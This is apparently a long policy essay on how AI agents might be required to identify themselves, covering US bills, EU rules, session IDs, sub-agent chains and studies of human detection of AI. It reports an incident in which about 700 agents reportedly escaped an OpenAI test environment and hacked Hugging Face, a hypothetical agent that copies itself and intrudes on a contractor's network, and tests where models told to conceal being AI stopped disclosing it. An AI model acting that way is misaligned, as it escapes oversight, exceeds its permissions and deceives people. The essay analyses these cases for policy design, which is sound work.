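Under the main US proposal on agents, identification instead happens before an agent does anything. Senator Mark Warner published the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as a discussion draft in June and introduced a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was still pending when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

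The bill is mostly about competition. It would give people the right to use the AI agents they choose on large online platforms, which could not simply shut out other companies' agents. The June draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. The restaurant would not qualify, so it would have no duty to deal with agents and no new way to identify them.

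Under the June draft, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's special interface. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for their own compliance, and the FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC would also write rules to ensure that a platform could verify an agent's request for access on a user's behalf, and that the user could easily withdraw permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would find or develop ways to check an agent's identity and registration.

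A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. The FTC could remove a provider from the register and seek penalties, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Registration is much closer to a driving licence than to giving one's name at the roadside. It creates the kind of official record needed to make a name alone useful, but every provider has to register before anyone suspects its agent of anything.

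The draft also treats a person who runs an agent solely for their own use as a provider. If Adeyemi ran such an agent at home, she would apparently have to register with a federal agency before it could book her a table through a large platform's interface. This is a heavy demand, since she could make the same booking herself without registering.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's web browser and act on the platform as if they were the user. Such an agent would log in the way the user does and show no registration. An operator with something to hide could presumably use this kind of agent, so the register might be most complete for the companies that are already easiest to find.

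When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents carried out the attack after escaping an isolated OpenAI test environment. The firm thinks the incident shows the relevance of registration and standards for authentication. Those measures could help a platform distinguish authorised agents from unknown ones. But the agents exploited security vulnerabilities, so a registration check at the platform's normal point of access would not have stopped them.

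Identification would also leave some disputes unresolved. The bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its instructions. If an agent booked an unwanted hotel room, the platform could learn which company provided the agent and still not know who had to pay. Tech Policy Press wrote that the conditions the June draft needed to work, including privacy and security protections, were not yet in place, and that this was probably why Warner had released it only for discussion. He formally introduced the bill about three weeks later.

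### Federal bills on chatbots

The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 7757, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The House passed it 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026). Its chatbot provisions come from an earlier bill written to protect minors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE BOTs Act* (2025). The House proposal would require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start of a user's first conversation, and again if the user directly asks, according to IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human*.

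According to the Office of Rep. Brett Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*, the duty falls on businesses that provide chatbots directly to consumers. It does not cover chat functions that are incidental to a website's main purpose. For the chatbot rules, the sponsor's summary defines knowledge to include what a provider "should have known". In *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects courts to apply this standard to a company that fails to learn that a user is a minor when a reasonably diligent person would have learned it.

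This standard partly resembles reasonable suspicion, because a court would ask what the available facts indicated. But reasonable suspicion requires the officer to have grounds for suspecting the person who must answer, while this standard requires the provider to draw conclusions about the user. A teenager doesn't need any grounds to ask a chatbot whether it is human.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the KIDS Act. The June House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would override state chatbot laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states protect minors more strongly. Utah's duty to disclose when asked could therefore probably continue alongside it. In August, Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee had advanced four proposals covering AI chatbots and other topics. Several senators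 had called the House package "toothless", so its disclosure rule may change before any version becomes law.

Representative Seth Magaziner's draft *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 11 August, would mainly require companies to disclose when advertisers have influenced a chatbot's answers. It would apply to companies whose consumer AI tools have more than 50,000 monthly active users. It would also prohibit them from instructing an AI system to deny, "when directly asked", that it is an AI or that it is in a commercial relationship.

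This duty is narrower than Utah's. A company would comply if its chatbot changed the subject when a user asked whether it was human. It would apparently also comply if the chatbot falsely claimed to be human without being instructed to. The wording is also odd. It forbids a company to "allow a covered tool" to instruct an AI system to lie, although the instruction would normally come from the company's staff. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but a defence lawyer could dispute that reading.

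The draft is stronger on sponsorship. The company must let users ask whether a commercial arrangement affected any response they received, and must keep an internal register of such arrangements. This addresses whose interests the AI is serving, though a truthful "yes" would not name the advertiser. Someone harmed by a violation could sue for actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award if the company acted knowingly. The FTC and state officials could also sue.

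Two other House bills from July 2026 differ widely in what triggers disclosure. The *People-First Chatbot Act*, H.R. 9619, would require notice before a chatbot produces any output, every hour after that, and each time a user asks whether it is a real person. The notice's lettering could be no smaller than the largest other text on the screen. The *Conversational AI Services Act*, H.R. 9757, which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 16 July, would require disclosure only where a reasonable person would believe they were dealing with a human.

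### How the rules compare

The table compares the main laws and bills on the five parts of an identification duty. The California entry describes the BOT Act as passed in 2018, and the AI AGENT Act entry describes the June draft.

| Rule | Who must answer | Who may ask | What triggers the duty | What counts as an answer | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | The supplier or licensed professional | The person dealing with the AI | A clear question, or a high-risk interaction with a licensed professional's AI | A statement that it is generative AI | A fine of up to $2,500 per violation |
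| California's BOT Act | The person using the bot | Nobody needs to ask | Intent to deceive for a sale or a vote | A clear statement that it is a bot | No penalty in the act itself |
| EU Article 50(1), as the Commission reads it | The provider, through the system's design | Nobody needs to ask, but anyone may | First contact, a later question or likely confusion | A statement that it is an AI and, for agents, the principal's name | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
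| AI AGENT Act | The agent's provider | A large platform or the FTC | Seeking access to the platform's interface | Registration and a verifiable request | Loss of access, removal from the register or penalties |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | A company with over 50,000 monthly users | The user | A direct question | Anything except a denial on instructions | Government action or a private lawsuit |
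| H.R. 7757 | The chatbot provider | The user | The first conversation or a direct question | A statement that it is an AI | Action by the FTC or a state |

None of these is a name-only duty. Most don't require a name, and the AI AGENT Act requires registration and proof that the user has authorised the agent. The Commission's passage on agents comes closest because it calls for a person's name without any supporting document. But it also calls for disclosure that the agent is an AI, and it rests on a non-binding reading of an article that doesn't mention names.

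None of these laws and bills depends on the asker's suspicion either. Utah's duty to disclose when asked most resembles a police demand for a name, but a Utah consumer may ask out of idle curiosity. The Conversational AI Services Act has an objective test, but like the EU's exception for obvious cases, it exempts the provider from disclosure when a reasonable person would already have realised they were dealing with AI.

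Legislators had little reason to make consumers justify asking whether they are dealing with an AI, since disclosing this doesn't reduce anyone's privacy. Under the Commission's guidelines, the agent should also name its principal, even if the restaurant has no reason to want the name.

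## Deciding whose name an agent must give

The European Commission wants agents to give the principal's name. Whether that is the right choice depends on what makes a person's name useful.

Larry Hiibel's name would have helped Deputy Dove because it belonged to the man in front of him. Hiibel had one body, which could be in only one place at a time, and Dove could arrest him if he stayed silent. He would still be the same person with the same name the next day, and any records about him would already be under that name.

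An AI agent has none of these advantages. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. Even one conversation may run on chips in several data centres. An operator can rename an agent in a minute, or end it after a call and start an identical one for the next. If the restaurant manager writes down "Ava", the agent that used that name may no longer exist by evening.

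Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and has a group of small open-source agents examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits, because the household's traffic has been passing through a defence contractor's network. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. That name is more precise than most human names, but nobody admits to running the agent, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

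It is also unclear what counts as the same agent over time. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes several answers that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered. One AI might be a model, a piece of hardware running it, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a conversation that continues even when a different model takes over. A drafter doesn't have to choose between these theories, because a legal duty needs a label that leads to a record and to somebody who can answer for what happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an agent has no registered legal identity through which consequences can reach it or the person behind it. So for now, an agent that is asked to identify itself has to name somebody else for its answer to be useful.

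### From "I am an AI" to the customer's name

The least informative answer is "I am an AI", which lets the manager take precautions but gives little help in choosing them. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, note that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one, and that some systems are easier for attackers to manipulate than others. The answer exposes nobody, but an investigator who learns only that "an AI" booked the table has no lead to follow.

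The name of the model or its provider lets the manager look up the product and report faults to the company. If fifty restaurants report the same mistake, an investigator can see that they all dealt with the same software. But the name may direct blame at the wrong company. In the story about the home network, Arbel and colleagues argue that the word "Claude" in the records is no reason to think that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. Misconduct or a mistake by some user is more likely. A product name is also easy to fake, since any attacker can put it in a message. And it reveals little about the customer, which protects their privacy but gives an investigator little help in finding them.

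The operator's name, "Harbour Travel", gives the manager a business to telephone, bill or refuse in future. A regulator can ask that business for its records or order it to stop the agent. Chan and colleagues explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company running an agent can normally see its inputs and outputs. But some companies promise business customers not to keep records of these inputs and outputs, so a complaint may arrive too late. Naming a travel firm reveals very little, but if a cancer clinic's agent phoned a patient's employer to rearrange a shift, naming the clinic could reveal the patient's illness.

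The principal's name, "Ruth Adeyemi", is the most useful one if the dispute is about the booking, because she is the person who was supposed to turn up. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that linking an agent to a legal person could help prove that it made a contract on that person's behalf. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identification, and they consider it necessary before anyone can ask whether a human did something wrong. But they note that the principal may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or hard to find. Even a principal who is easy to find may have been unable to predict what the agent would do.

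The user's name exposes the most. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions would reveal far more than a list of the airline websites they had visited. If every service also learned the traveller's name, the services could combine what they knew. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority to do something without learning who granted it. A restaurant that has already taken a deposit may not need a verified name.

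### Numbering each session

*IDs for AI Systems* proposes identifying each *instance* of an AI system, rather than only the product or company. An instance is roughly one chat session, with a particular user and interaction history. Two sessions of the same product can behave differently because their users gave different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. A record about the whole product would not show these differences.

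Each ID would contain a unique identifier and some *attributes*, which are any information that might help someone deal with that session. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its maintenance history. In the simplest version, the identifier would combine a number for the system with a number for the session, and the attributes would be the system's published documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any sessions that created this one or were created by it.

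The proposal includes rules for numbering agents that are copied or changed. A new chat gets a new number, but a saved chat that the user reopens keeps its old one, because its earlier incidents may still be relevant. If a user asks for a different reply and then continues both versions of the conversation, each branch gets its own number and a link to their common ancestor. When two sessions merge, the combined session gets a third number with links to both. These rules let an investigator follow an agent through most of the changes that make a name like "Ava" useless, though they don't settle what an agent really is.

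The paper gives three examples of how IDs might help:

- **A malfunctioning agent.** An agent that recommends films and products starts sending spam to discussion forums. Each forum could block it separately, but it would remain free to bother others. With an ID, several forums can report the same agent to the company running it, which can shut it down. This fails if the company ignores the reports.
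- **A safety check.** Before sharing sensitive information with somebody else's agent, a user wants to know that no attacker has slipped instructions into it. A trusted auditor checks the agent's history and attaches a certificate to its ID. The auditor may have to read the whole history to do this, which is a serious loss of privacy.
- **Scam calls.** A user's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone service records an ID with every call, and the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

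In the scam example, IDs might only save police time, since they can already ask internet providers to trace addresses. The scammer could also avoid IDs by using a company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents at home. The telephone service could respond by refusing to connect agents without IDs, but that would make a voluntary scheme more like a licence.

Chan and colleagues concede other weaknesses. A company can't detect every new session, especially when a user combines agents from several companies. A user can break the link to an earlier session by manually copying its text into a new one. People may lend their IDs or ignore those they receive. If criminals can forge IDs, investigators may accuse innocent users. Businesses could also record an ID each time they see it, as advertisers do with web cookies, and learn a great deal about the user of a long-running agent.

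For these reasons the paper recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact humans, as in the call to the restaurant. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

The answer "I am session 7731" is also meaningless to a manager who doesn't know which company issued the number, just as an airline booking reference is little use without the name of the airline.

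### How far each name narrows the search

These numbers are invented. At 3.10 on Friday afternoon, the software company's telephone agent is running in 2,000,000 sessions around the world. Harbour Travel operates 4,000 of them, and one of these has just booked the table for six.

If the manager learns only the provider's name, any of the 2,000,000 sessions could have made the call. The operator's name narrows these to 4,000, and the session number narrows them to one. But the manager also knows when the phone rang. If Harbour Travel keeps records of the numbers its agents dialled, as it presumably does, it can search its 4,000 sessions for the one that called this restaurant at 3.10. An operator's name and a time may therefore identify the session almost as well as a session number, provided the operator cooperates.

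The best name to have depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Provider's name (fits 2,000,000 sessions) | Operator's name (fits 4,000) | Session number (fits 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software hears "eight" as "eighteen" | Traces the fault once several restaurants report it | Shows only Harbour Travel's share of the errors | Shows one error |
| Harbour Travel books three restaurants per client and cancels two | Cannot separate Harbour Travel from other operators | Traces the practice | Shows one cancelled booking |
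| A client books tables as a prank | Cannot find the client | Finds the client if Harbour Travel can match the call to an account | Finds the client if Harbour Travel keeps account records |
| An attacker hijacks one session | Cannot find the session | Narrows the search | Finds the session, though not necessarily the attacker |
| A stranger's agent pretends to be Harbour Travel's | Cannot find the stranger | Leads to the wrong company | May reveal the lie, if Harbour Travel never issued the number |

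A more specific identifier is therefore not always more useful. Harbour Travel's triple bookings are visible only to somebody who can group many calls under one name. A session number that changes with each call hides the pattern unless it also shows who issued it. The prank does require an identifier more specific than Harbour Travel's name, because the restaurant has no complaint against the company's other clients.

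The principal's name doesn't fit neatly into this sequence. If Adeyemi had three errands running at once, her name would match three sessions, and the provider or operator would still have to find them. Her name also wouldn't help anyone detect a software fault or Harbour Travel's triple bookings, since each affected restaurant would hear a different customer's name.

### Chains of sub-agents

So far, the same agent has taken the instructions and made the call. Suppose instead that Harbour Travel's agent passes its telephone work to a second firm, Lark Calls, whose agent phones the restaurant. "Lark Calls", "Harbour Travel" and "Ruth Adeyemi" are now all truthful answers to "Who is calling?", but each would direct the manager to a different party.

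*RAILS* (2026) gives an example from freight, where more money is at stake. One agent asks a broker's agent to find transport, and the broker's agent asks a carrier's agent to make the booking. The carrier's agent reserves a slot at a port and agrees to fees above the limit the first agent set. Once made, the reservation is practically irreversible. The fault could lie with any of the three agents. *RAILS* proposes that both sides sign a new record at every handover, so that an investigator can examine each decision to delegate as well as the final result.

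Without such records, the last agent may not know whom it is working for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that each handover can shorten or lose part of the original instructions. The last agent may then present a credential that identifies the software environment it runs in but not the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an existing technical standard can list a whole chain of parties acting for one another, but the list does not limit what each may do. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no protocol can yet prove which human authorised a particular action three or four handovers later. It also cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communications between agents.

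The agent on the phone may therefore be unable to comply with a rule that it name the original principal, because it may not know the name. It can always know the name of the business running it, because that business can program the name into it. Lark Calls can then tell an investigator that Harbour Travel hired it, and Harbour Travel can identify Adeyemi. Tracing the principal this way is slower than hearing every name at once, and it fails if any firm in the chain keeps no records. But it reveals each further name only to someone with a reason to ask for it.

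The restaurant might well prefer to hear "Harbour Travel", as it probably would if a human call centre were calling for the firm. Lark Calls could give both names. If the law requires only one, the nearest operator's name is the safer minimum, because that operator can stop the calls immediately.

Chains inside a single company are easier to handle. If Harbour Travel's agent starts seventeen copies of itself to phone seventeen restaurants, every copy can truthfully answer "Harbour Travel". Telling the copies apart is harder. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national identity system in which sub-agents can share their parent's digital key. Anyone checking a signature can tell which group of agents it came from, but not which agent in the group acted.

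### People who run their own agents

An operator disclosure names Ruth Adeyemi, a private person, if she runs an agent on her own laptop, but not if she uses Harbour Travel.

For one dinner this does little harm, since Adeyemi would give her name if she phoned the restaurant herself. The danger is greater if her agent has to give the same full name to every shop, landlord and clinic it contacts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reduced anonymity can lead to doxxing, the malicious publication of someone's private details, and that attackers could use agents' IDs to target particular users. People who care most about privacy may be the most likely to run their own agents, in which case the rule would burden them most.

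Exempting individuals altogether would be a mistake, because a scammer could use the exemption by running an agent at home. Chan and colleagues suggest a better model in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, where they compare agents to cars. A register links a car's number plate to its driver, but a passer-by who reads the plate doesn't learn the driver's name. An agent could similarly carry a number, and a trusted intermediary could keep the matching name and release it only to someone with a good enough reason.

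He and colleagues, some of whom work for bodies that run the Chinese system, described such an arrangement before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which agents belong to the same person but not who that person is. A business sees only proof that a verified person stands behind the agent. A legal authority needs information from both bodies to learn the name.

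This protects Adeyemi from the restaurant much better than from the state. The paper acknowledges that a government able to compel both bodies can identify anyone, and that the State Information Center can link all of one person's agents into a profile without a name. The scheme also depends on people registering honestly. A criminal could persuade someone else to register the agent, and investigators would then trace it to that person instead of the criminal.

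*IDs for AI Systems* leaves open how people who run their own agents would get IDs. It suggests an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Until such a service exists, these people can give either their real name or an answer that nobody can trace.

### The closest equivalent to a human name

Of the five answers, the operator's name comes closest to doing what a human name does. "Harbour Travel" stays the same when the agent restarts, makes copies of itself or switches to another model. It leads to the company's records of sessions and customers, and to a business that can stop the calls, explain them or pay for a lost booking.

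The main alternative is the principal's name, which also lasts and belongs to someone who can be held to a promise. It is better for collecting a cancellation fee. But Adeyemi may know only that she asked for a table, while Harbour Travel can find out why its agent phoned four times. An investigator who starts with the operator can usually identify the principal. One who starts with Adeyemi can ask which service she used, but she may never have heard of Lark Calls.

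Arbel and colleagues would object that naming humans and their companies is not enough, because agents make decisions that no human foresaw. They argue that the law should also be able to tell agents apart and impose consequences on them directly. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave.

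Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate. An agent acting for such a corporation could name an entity that has assets and records. For the restaurant, though, this would be much like hearing "Harbour Travel", because the manager would have the name of a company to bill or sue. Legislators would also have to create a new kind of legal person, which is far more than a name-only duty needs.

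In the invented example, the operator's name still matches 4,000 sessions. If a rule for agents could require one more item, a new number for each session would distinguish them, much as a date of birth distinguishes people who share a name. The number would also reveal much less about Adeyemi than her name does.

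## Deciding who may ask and what must trigger the duty

A rule could require an agent to say "Harbour Travel" and give a session number without specifying when it must do so. The duty might begin when somebody has reasonable suspicion, when somebody clearly asks, or after something goes wrong, as in an accident. The rule might also have no trigger and require the agent to show its identity at all times.

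| Trigger | Existing example | Whom it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Nevada's stop-and-identify statute | The person who would have to answer | People who notice nothing get no answer |
| Any clear request | Utah's AI disclosure law | Anyone who thinks to ask | People have to stay alert |
| An event | California's hit-and-run law | People who have suffered a loss | The answer comes after the harm |
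| None | The EU's duty to disclose at first contact | Everybody, including people who suspect nothing | Every honest agent must disclose, however trivial the contact |

Only the reasonable suspicion requirement exists to protect the person who has to answer. Before borrowing it for AI agents, a drafter should work out what an agent's operator or principal needs protection from.

### What suspicion limits

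Under police law, officers need reasonable suspicion to hold someone, but not to ask for a name. This requirement spares most people from being held by an armed officer in a stop they may not leave, where silence can lead to arrest.

Private citizens once had a similar power. In *Hiibel*, the U.S. Supreme Court traced stop-and-identify statutes to English vagrancy laws. Those laws reflected an old right of private persons to "arrest any suspicious night-walker" and hold him until he accounted for himself. Suspicion was needed to detain him, not merely to question him.

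A restaurant manager who asks who is calling detains nobody, because the agent can answer in one sentence or hang up. A suspicion requirement would therefore limit only the asking, and it would do that badly. The manager could always claim that the voice sounded odd, and nobody would check. The agent would also have to judge whether the manager's suspicion was reasonable before it knew whether it had to answer. Harbour Travel can program an agent to recognise "Which company are you calling from?", but the agent can't see the evidence behind the manager's suspicion, such as notes on the afternoon's other calls. An operator that preferred not to answer could tell its agent to treat every suspicion as unreasonable.

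A question that takes little effort can still do harm. A stranger with a simple script could message ten thousand agents and record the names they gave. The list would reveal little if it named travel companies, but if it named private people who run their own agents, it could show who was looking for a flat or a clinic. Requiring suspicion wouldn't prevent this, because the stranger could program the script to include a claim of suspicion in every message. It would be more effective to limit the duty to people whom the agent has contacted or is already dealing with, and to restrict what they may do with the answer, much as New York restricts police databases.

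Suspicious questions can also hurt humans. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* relays a Bloomberg report that callers increasingly mistake human call-centre workers for chatbots. "They just end up yelling at me and hanging up," one worker said. A suspicion requirement would not have helped these workers, because the callers were already suspicious.

### How well people recognise an AI

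A duty triggered by suspicion that the caller is an AI is also circular, because the manager will suspect the agent only if something gives it away. The better the agent imitates a person, the less often it has to identify itself, so the rule would miss the convincing agents, which people have the most reason to ask about. How much this matters depends on how often people can tell an AI from a person.

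People often can't tell an AI from a human in text. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments in which nearly 500 participants chatted with a person and a language model at the same time, then chose which was human. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication. A company that operates an AI agent can write such instructions just as easily, so whether anyone becomes suspicious depends partly on the company the duty is supposed to bind.

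Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, to do worse in Finnish because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English. Their 36 judges could ask anything, with no time limit, and compare the model's answers with a person's. Of these, 17 judges correctly identified the model, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models, but a busy restaurant manager is unlikely to do that.

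AI text still differs measurably from human text, but people found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people pairs of short written answers, one by a human and one by an AI, and scored how well they could tell them apart on a scale where zero means guessing. When asked to pick out the AI's answer, people scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to pick out the human's answer, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 as the judge.

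Software might therefore notice what the manager misses. But an operator can add typing errors on purpose, and AI judges have done badly elsewhere. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small study of group chats, 17 people told AI participants from humans with 72% accuracy, while AI judges were 47% accurate. People did much better here than in the Finnish study, perhaps partly because the AI participants' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans'. The Finnish researchers told their model to match the length of the human's answers, an instruction an operator could easily give too.

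Recorded voices are about as difficult. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 listeners short clips, half of real voices and half of AI copies of real people's voices. Listeners identified 60.8% of the copies as AI but also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. They did somewhat better with longer and unscripted clips. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 30 listeners on labelled examples for about 12 minutes, which barely helped.

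Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that convincing AI voices can also make people doubt real ones. They played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners, mixed with different AI voices for each group. Listeners judged the human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the AI voices were generic and fairly easy to recognise, but only 62% of the time when the AI voices were copies of real people's voices. They judged the copies to be human 58% of the time. As agents improve, people may suspect humans more often and agents less often.

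The UK listeners in that study rated British accents as more human than American ones. Lavan and colleagues think familiarity may explain this. If a rule depended on how callers sound, people with unfamiliar accents might be questioned more often than others.

The best evidence that people can still recognise an AI comes from spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems, then asked 397 others to judge those recordings along with conversations between humans. Across 2,968 judgements, the systems passed as human 7% to 31% of the time, while people speaking English passed 87% of the time. The systems' rhythm was too regular, and they left out breaths and fillers such as "um".

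This suggests that the restaurant manager has some ability to recognise a machine by ear. But Li and colleagues had collected the judgements by September 2025, and they tested models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have since replaced. Their listeners also knew that some speakers were machines, and their only task was to decide which. People who aren't expecting a machine may take longer. A radio host in Brisbane talked for several minutes with "Daniel", a cold-calling property assistant, before realising it was an AI, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026).

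### What suspicion finds in 1,000 contacts

Even fairly good cues produce many mistakes when most callers are human. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant chain receives 1,000 calls and messages, 50 of them from AI agents. If staff find 60% of the agents and 10% of the humans suspicious, they will challenge 30 agents and 95 humans. Fewer than a quarter of those challenged are agents, and the other 20 agents go unchallenged.

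The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time. The second row uses the error rates that Barrington and colleagues measured with short clips, and those rates may not hold for real calls.

| Assumptions | Agents challenged | Humans challenged | Agents that pass unasked | Share of challenges that reach an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents; cues flag 60% of agents and 10% of humans | 30 | 95 | 20 | 24% |
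| 50 agents; cues flag 60.8% of agents and 32.6% of humans | 30 | 310 | 20 | 9% |
| 50 better agents; cues flag 20% of agents and 10% of humans | 10 | 95 | 40 | 10% |
| 500 agents; cues flag 60% of agents and 10% of humans | 300 | 50 | 200 | 86% |

If half of all contacts come from agents, suspicion is usually right, but 200 agents still pass unasked.

Mistakes also have different consequences here than in a police stop. If police stopped 95 innocent people to find 30 suspects, they would seriously intrude on all 95. A human diner asked "Are you an AI?" can say no and carry on with the booking, since a rule about AI agents puts no duty on humans. The question may be rude, but it does much less harm than a detention. The 20 agents that pass as human are the greater worry, because they probably include most of those whose operators worked hardest to make them sound human.

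If the duty applied to any clear request, staff could ask all 1,000 callers, but they would probably still ask mainly the ones they suspected. Only a duty to disclose at first contact would cover the 20 agents they did not suspect. Under any trigger, a dishonest operator could still ignore the duty or have its agent lie.

### Suspecting an AI or suspecting wrongdoing

The manager might suspect that the caller is a machine or that the booking is false. Only a false booking resembles the crime that police must suspect, and only that would give the manager a grievance against Ruth Adeyemi.

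The two suspicions also rest on different evidence. A suspicion that the caller is an AI depends on its voice or writing, and better models will weaken that evidence. Suspicion of wrongdoing comes from conduct, such as four large bookings for the busiest hour from a customer who failed to appear last month. A perfect imitation of a human voice doesn't hide that conduct, which would be just as suspect from a human caller. Agents can still make a pattern harder to see. The manager connected the afternoon's calls because they came in the same voice, and Harbour Travel could give its agent a different voice for every call.

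If a rule uses suspicion, it should require suspicion of wrongdoing, and only for disclosing a private person's name, whether that person is a company's client or runs the agent alone. An agent should disclose that it is an AI and name the business that runs it even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. Someone other than the manager should decide whether the suspicion is strong enough, since the manager wants the name and has nothing to lose by claiming to be suspicious. That could be a regulator, a court, or an independent body that holds the names.

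An exception makes sense where the business's name would reveal something private, as when a cancer clinic's agent phones a patient's employer. The agent could say that it is an AI and give a number that a regulator could trace.

### Answering any clear request

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, argue that an AI should say what it is whenever a user directly asks. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. They point out that a business can leave an AI label off its website, and that people stop noticing labels they see every day. A phone call has no screen to put a label on. If developers train the model to answer honestly, it can keep doing so when another business builds it into a product. Disclosure on request also lets people role-play with a chatbot without constant reminders that it isn't human.

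Gausen and colleagues define fairly precisely which questions trigger disclosure. Under their definition, an AI must disclose what it is when asked "Are you a human?", because it can't truthfully say yes, but not when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", which concerns a role an AI can play. This distinction would help a drafter decide which questions about an agent's nature should count, but it doesn't cover questions about who runs the agent. A rule that required operator disclosure would also have to list questions such as "Which company are you calling from?"

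Both sides can also observe a request, and a recording can later show whether somebody made it. A regulator could test compliance by phoning an agent and asking, without first inventing grounds for suspicion.

The main burden falls on the people who have to remember to ask. Gausen and colleagues warn that if hard-to-detect AI systems are always a possibility, people may become suspicious by default, which is tiring. Asking also doesn't guarantee an honest answer. In their tests, disclosure rates were often high under ordinary conditions but fell substantially when the model was playing a role, and instructions to conceal that it was an AI could almost eliminate disclosure.

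### Identification after an accident

An event can trigger a duty without anyone asking or suspecting anything. The classic case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971). California required a driver involved in an accident that damaged property to stop, find the property's owner and give the name and address of both the driver and the vehicle's owner. If he couldn't find the owner, he could leave a written notice and tell the police. A driver who did neither risked up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both.

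Prosecutors charged a driver named Byers with passing another vehicle unsafely and with failing to stop and identify himself after the resulting accident. He argued that giving his name would have helped convict him of the unsafe passing. The California Supreme Court thought his fear reasonable. It kept the duty but barred prosecutors from using what drivers disclosed. It also ruled that punishing Byers would be unfair because he could not have known about this new protection.

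The U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside, five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for four justices, stressed that the law applied to all drivers, not to a "highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". He also reasoned that driving is lawful, that an accident may be nobody's fault, and that the law was meant to help people settle claims for damage. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who cast the fifth vote, accepted that the risk of incrimination was real but thought the state's non-criminal need for the information outweighed it.

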